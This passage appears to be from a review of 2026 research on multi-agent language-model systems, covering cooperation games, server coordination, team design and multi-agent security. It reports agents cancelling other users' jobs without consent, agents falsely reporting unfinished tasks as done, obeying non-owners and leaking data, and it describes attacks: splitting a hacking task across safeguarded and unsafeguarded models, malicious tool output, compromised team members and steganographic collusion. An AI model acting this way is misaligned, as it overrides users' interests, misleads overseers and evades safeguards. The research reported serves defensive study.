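| Stag Hunt | Cooperating is best, but only if the other player does too | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | The players must pick the same option without talking | 180 | 80% |
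| Battle of the Sexes | The players must match but prefer different options | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | The same outcome is best for both | 28 | 100% |

Overall, the models reached the best total outcome 61% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 98% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. A designer who replaces one model with another may therefore change the decision rule even if the instructions stay the same.

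Small changes in presentation also affected the results. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, the best outcome became 10.6 percentage points less common. When they removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemma and left only the payoffs, the models made the selfish choice about 91% of the time. Shuffling the order of the options in Coordination games lowered the success rate by 10.5 points. An agent in a congestion game looks only at delays, so none of these changes would affect it.

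### Do written incentives help?

Cobben and colleagues then described five mechanisms in the prompts of six models. Players could exchange non-binding messages, sign binding contracts, face penalties for breaking an agreement, pay each other, or get private advice from a trusted mediator. Without any mechanism, these models reached the best outcome 62% of the time. All five mechanisms raised the average, with gains ranging from 3 points for contracts to 31 points for the mediator.

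Messages and contracts backfired in Chicken, where mutual crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. When models learned that the other player would give way, they often went straight ahead, much as human drivers did when automatic steering protected them from a crash.

No money changed hands in these games, and nothing enforced the contracts. The results therefore show how models respond to a description of an incentive, but not whether the gains would last if agents learned from experience that nobody collects the penalties. The mediator may have done best simply because models tend to follow advice. If so, an attacker posing as the mediator would benefit too.

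### Identical agents on two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment similar to the server problem. Each of 16 agents had one job to finish before a deadline and could send it to server A or server B. Server B could finish two jobs per round. Server A failed and then recovered. It could then finish six jobs per round, but the status report still listed it as down.

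How often the agents tried A depended on the report's layout. In one test, the instructions explained that A might recover, and the agents had so far used only B. With a compact report, 1.4% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried A. With a longer report that gave the same capacities but labelled them as delayed and dated each one separately, 99.3% did.

In another test, nine agents had one round left, and the researchers showed them a record of a successful request at A. The group could finish eight jobs by sending, for example, seven requests to A and two to B. Four of the five models sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and finished about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and finished 4.9 jobs.

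Sending everything to A isn't an equilibrium. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6/9 chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. The agents hadn't been told that nine remained, but telling two of the models didn't solve the problem. Haiku still sent every request to A.

The agents crowded onto A because they ran the same model, read the same prompt and chose at the same time, so any reason for one to choose A applied to all of them. This doesn't arise in Brown's model because it describes a system that has already settled, in which each scheduler responds to where the other jobs are.

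Ezaki and colleagues reduced the crowding by giving each agent a random number without explaining what it was for:

| Jobs finished, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Different numbers helped because the agents could use them to make different choices. Haiku did not use its numbers, but when the instructions specified which numbers should go to which server, it finished 7.46 jobs on average. A designer who runs many copies of one model may therefore need to give the copies different inputs and instructions for using them.

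### One agent each, or one for everyone?

Central control made no difference to Yi and Wei's vehicles, which all shared one objective. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different users. They compared a single agent serving everyone with teams in which each user had their own, across 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
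- Programmers need their changes tested and merged before a release deadline.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Friends place a group order or booking, and one of them has a special request.

In the first three settings, the Claude models achieved these results:

| | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one each |
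|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging changes (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The separate agents could send each other messages. Without messages, the teams that shared a computing budget achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value. In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as a team did.

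The teams failed in different ways. On the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a designer who looked only at the total score could miss the problem.

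In the group orders, agents often acted too soon. The agent placing the order had been sent the special request at least 94% of the time, but had it in view when ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. This restricted the agent's actions without changing its goals. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

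Other fixes relied on instructions. On the computing budget, adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, higher than the single agent's.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of conflicting interests, because the single agent also had everyone's requests in one place. The study left out attackers, who could do great damage by taking over one agent that serves everyone.

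### Who checks the whole system?

Teams can also do worse when all the agents have the same goals. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The two goals were incompatible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

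The researchers compared one agent with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

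Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. The programmers kept to their own parts of the code. Compared with single agents, teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. The researchers estimated how much each change improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the models, and how much of the improvement these three behaviours explained:

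| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Name a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Write a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. The document seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the code. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

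The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. The experiments also used only Claude models, but they suggest that a shared objective isn't enough unless someone is responsible for the result.

### Designing a team that an attacker will join

A safety lead who can change any file would be a valuable target for an attacker. *MaMa* looks for team designs that still work after an attacker takes over a member. The designer acts as a Stackelberg leader and chooses the agents, their tools and who can talk to whom. The attacker sees the design and rewrites the instructions of a fixed number of agents, usually one, to make the team as unsafe as possible. The designer wants to maximize

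quality of the work with no attack + η × safety under the worst attack

where η is the weight given to safety, set to 1 in the main tests.

Nobody can calculate the worst attack exactly, so two language models search for good attacks and team designs. The attacking model tries 25 attacks on each design and passes on the five most harmful. The designing model uses these to propose a new team, and the process repeats. At the end, the program keeps the team with the best combined score.

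The paper tested this in six environments. In four of them, another language model rated safety from 1 (worst) to 5. The initial teams already had common protections, such as limits on which tools each agent could use:

| Task | Initial team, no attack | Initial team, attacked | MaMa's team, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
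| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The quality of the work stayed about the same or improved. The best designs often have one agent request an action, another prepare it and a third approve it. In one example, the attacker had taken over a central planner that could give orders to everyone, so the designing model added a safety agent to filter those orders. These results support not letting any agent act alone, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues' results support giving one agent clear responsibility. A designer could combine the two by making a safety lead responsible for checking the whole system but requiring a second agent to approve the lead's changes.

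Most of the teams stayed fairly safe with up to three compromised agents, but safety often fell sharply beyond that. Preparing for more attackers from the start could lower quality. When the designing model planned for three attackers in the personal assistant task, the quality rating was 1.5, compared with 3.4 when it planned for one.

MaMa's teams also resisted malicious text hidden in a tool's output, usually at least as well as teams with other defences. In the personal assistant task, these attacks succeeded 24% of the time against MaMa's team, compared with 46% for the standard defences. But in the coding task, MaMa's team did slightly worse than a simple defence that marked tool output as data.

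In theory, a Stackelberg leader knows the attacker's best response, but MaMa's designer knows only the best of 25 attempts by a particular model. MaMa's safety scores are therefore evidence about the attacks tried and don't guarantee safety against stronger ones.

### When honest agents do the attacker's work

MaMa assumes that the attacker controls a fixed number of agents and that the rest are honest. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) explains why this distinction is often unclear. Harmful behaviour may come from a person's orders, from something the agent learned in training, or from both. The damage can look the same, but the remedies differ. For example, tighter access controls might stop a malicious user but wouldn't correct a goal the model learned in training.

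Agents that are safe individually can also be unsafe together, even if none of them looks like an attacker. The survey describes an experiment in which an attacker gave the difficult parts of a hacking task to a capable model with strict safeguards and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model without them. Together, the models produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone.

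Malicious instructions can also spread, as in work cited by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues where agents that read a malicious message passed it on to others. This is a serious problem for Byzantine protocols. A limit of 9 compromised participants in 30 makes sense if an attacker has to break into each computer separately, but 30 agents running the same model might all follow instructions on the same malicious web page.

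Agents may also collude without an observer noticing. Models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and some methods make the messages statistically undetectable. Finding out who caused harm can also be hard, because many agents use the login details of a person or another service and pass tasks along a chain.

Some defences make other problems worse. Public keys let agents prove who they are, but colluding agents could use the same keys to authenticate their hidden messages. Defences can also make agents less useful. In a simulated chemistry laboratory, instructions that limited the spread of malicious messages also made agents less willing to cooperate.

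### People, agents and an attacker together

A search found no controlled experiment from 2026 that put people, language-model agents and an attacker in one system. The closest was *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, files and the ability to run commands. Some interactions were friendly and others were attacks. The agents sometimes obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, spread unsafe practices to each other, or reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. Its eleven case studies show what can go wrong, but the study didn't compare decision rules or measure how ordinary users would respond to them.

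Other experiments include an attacker but no people. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), an attacker changes what agents believe by altering their profiles or memories, but the "humans" are only participants that the agents are told are human. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) has groups of two to five language-model agents play a Stag Hunt in which corrupted members report the opposite of the truth. The earlier road experiment put people and language-model agents in the same congestion game, but it had no attacker.
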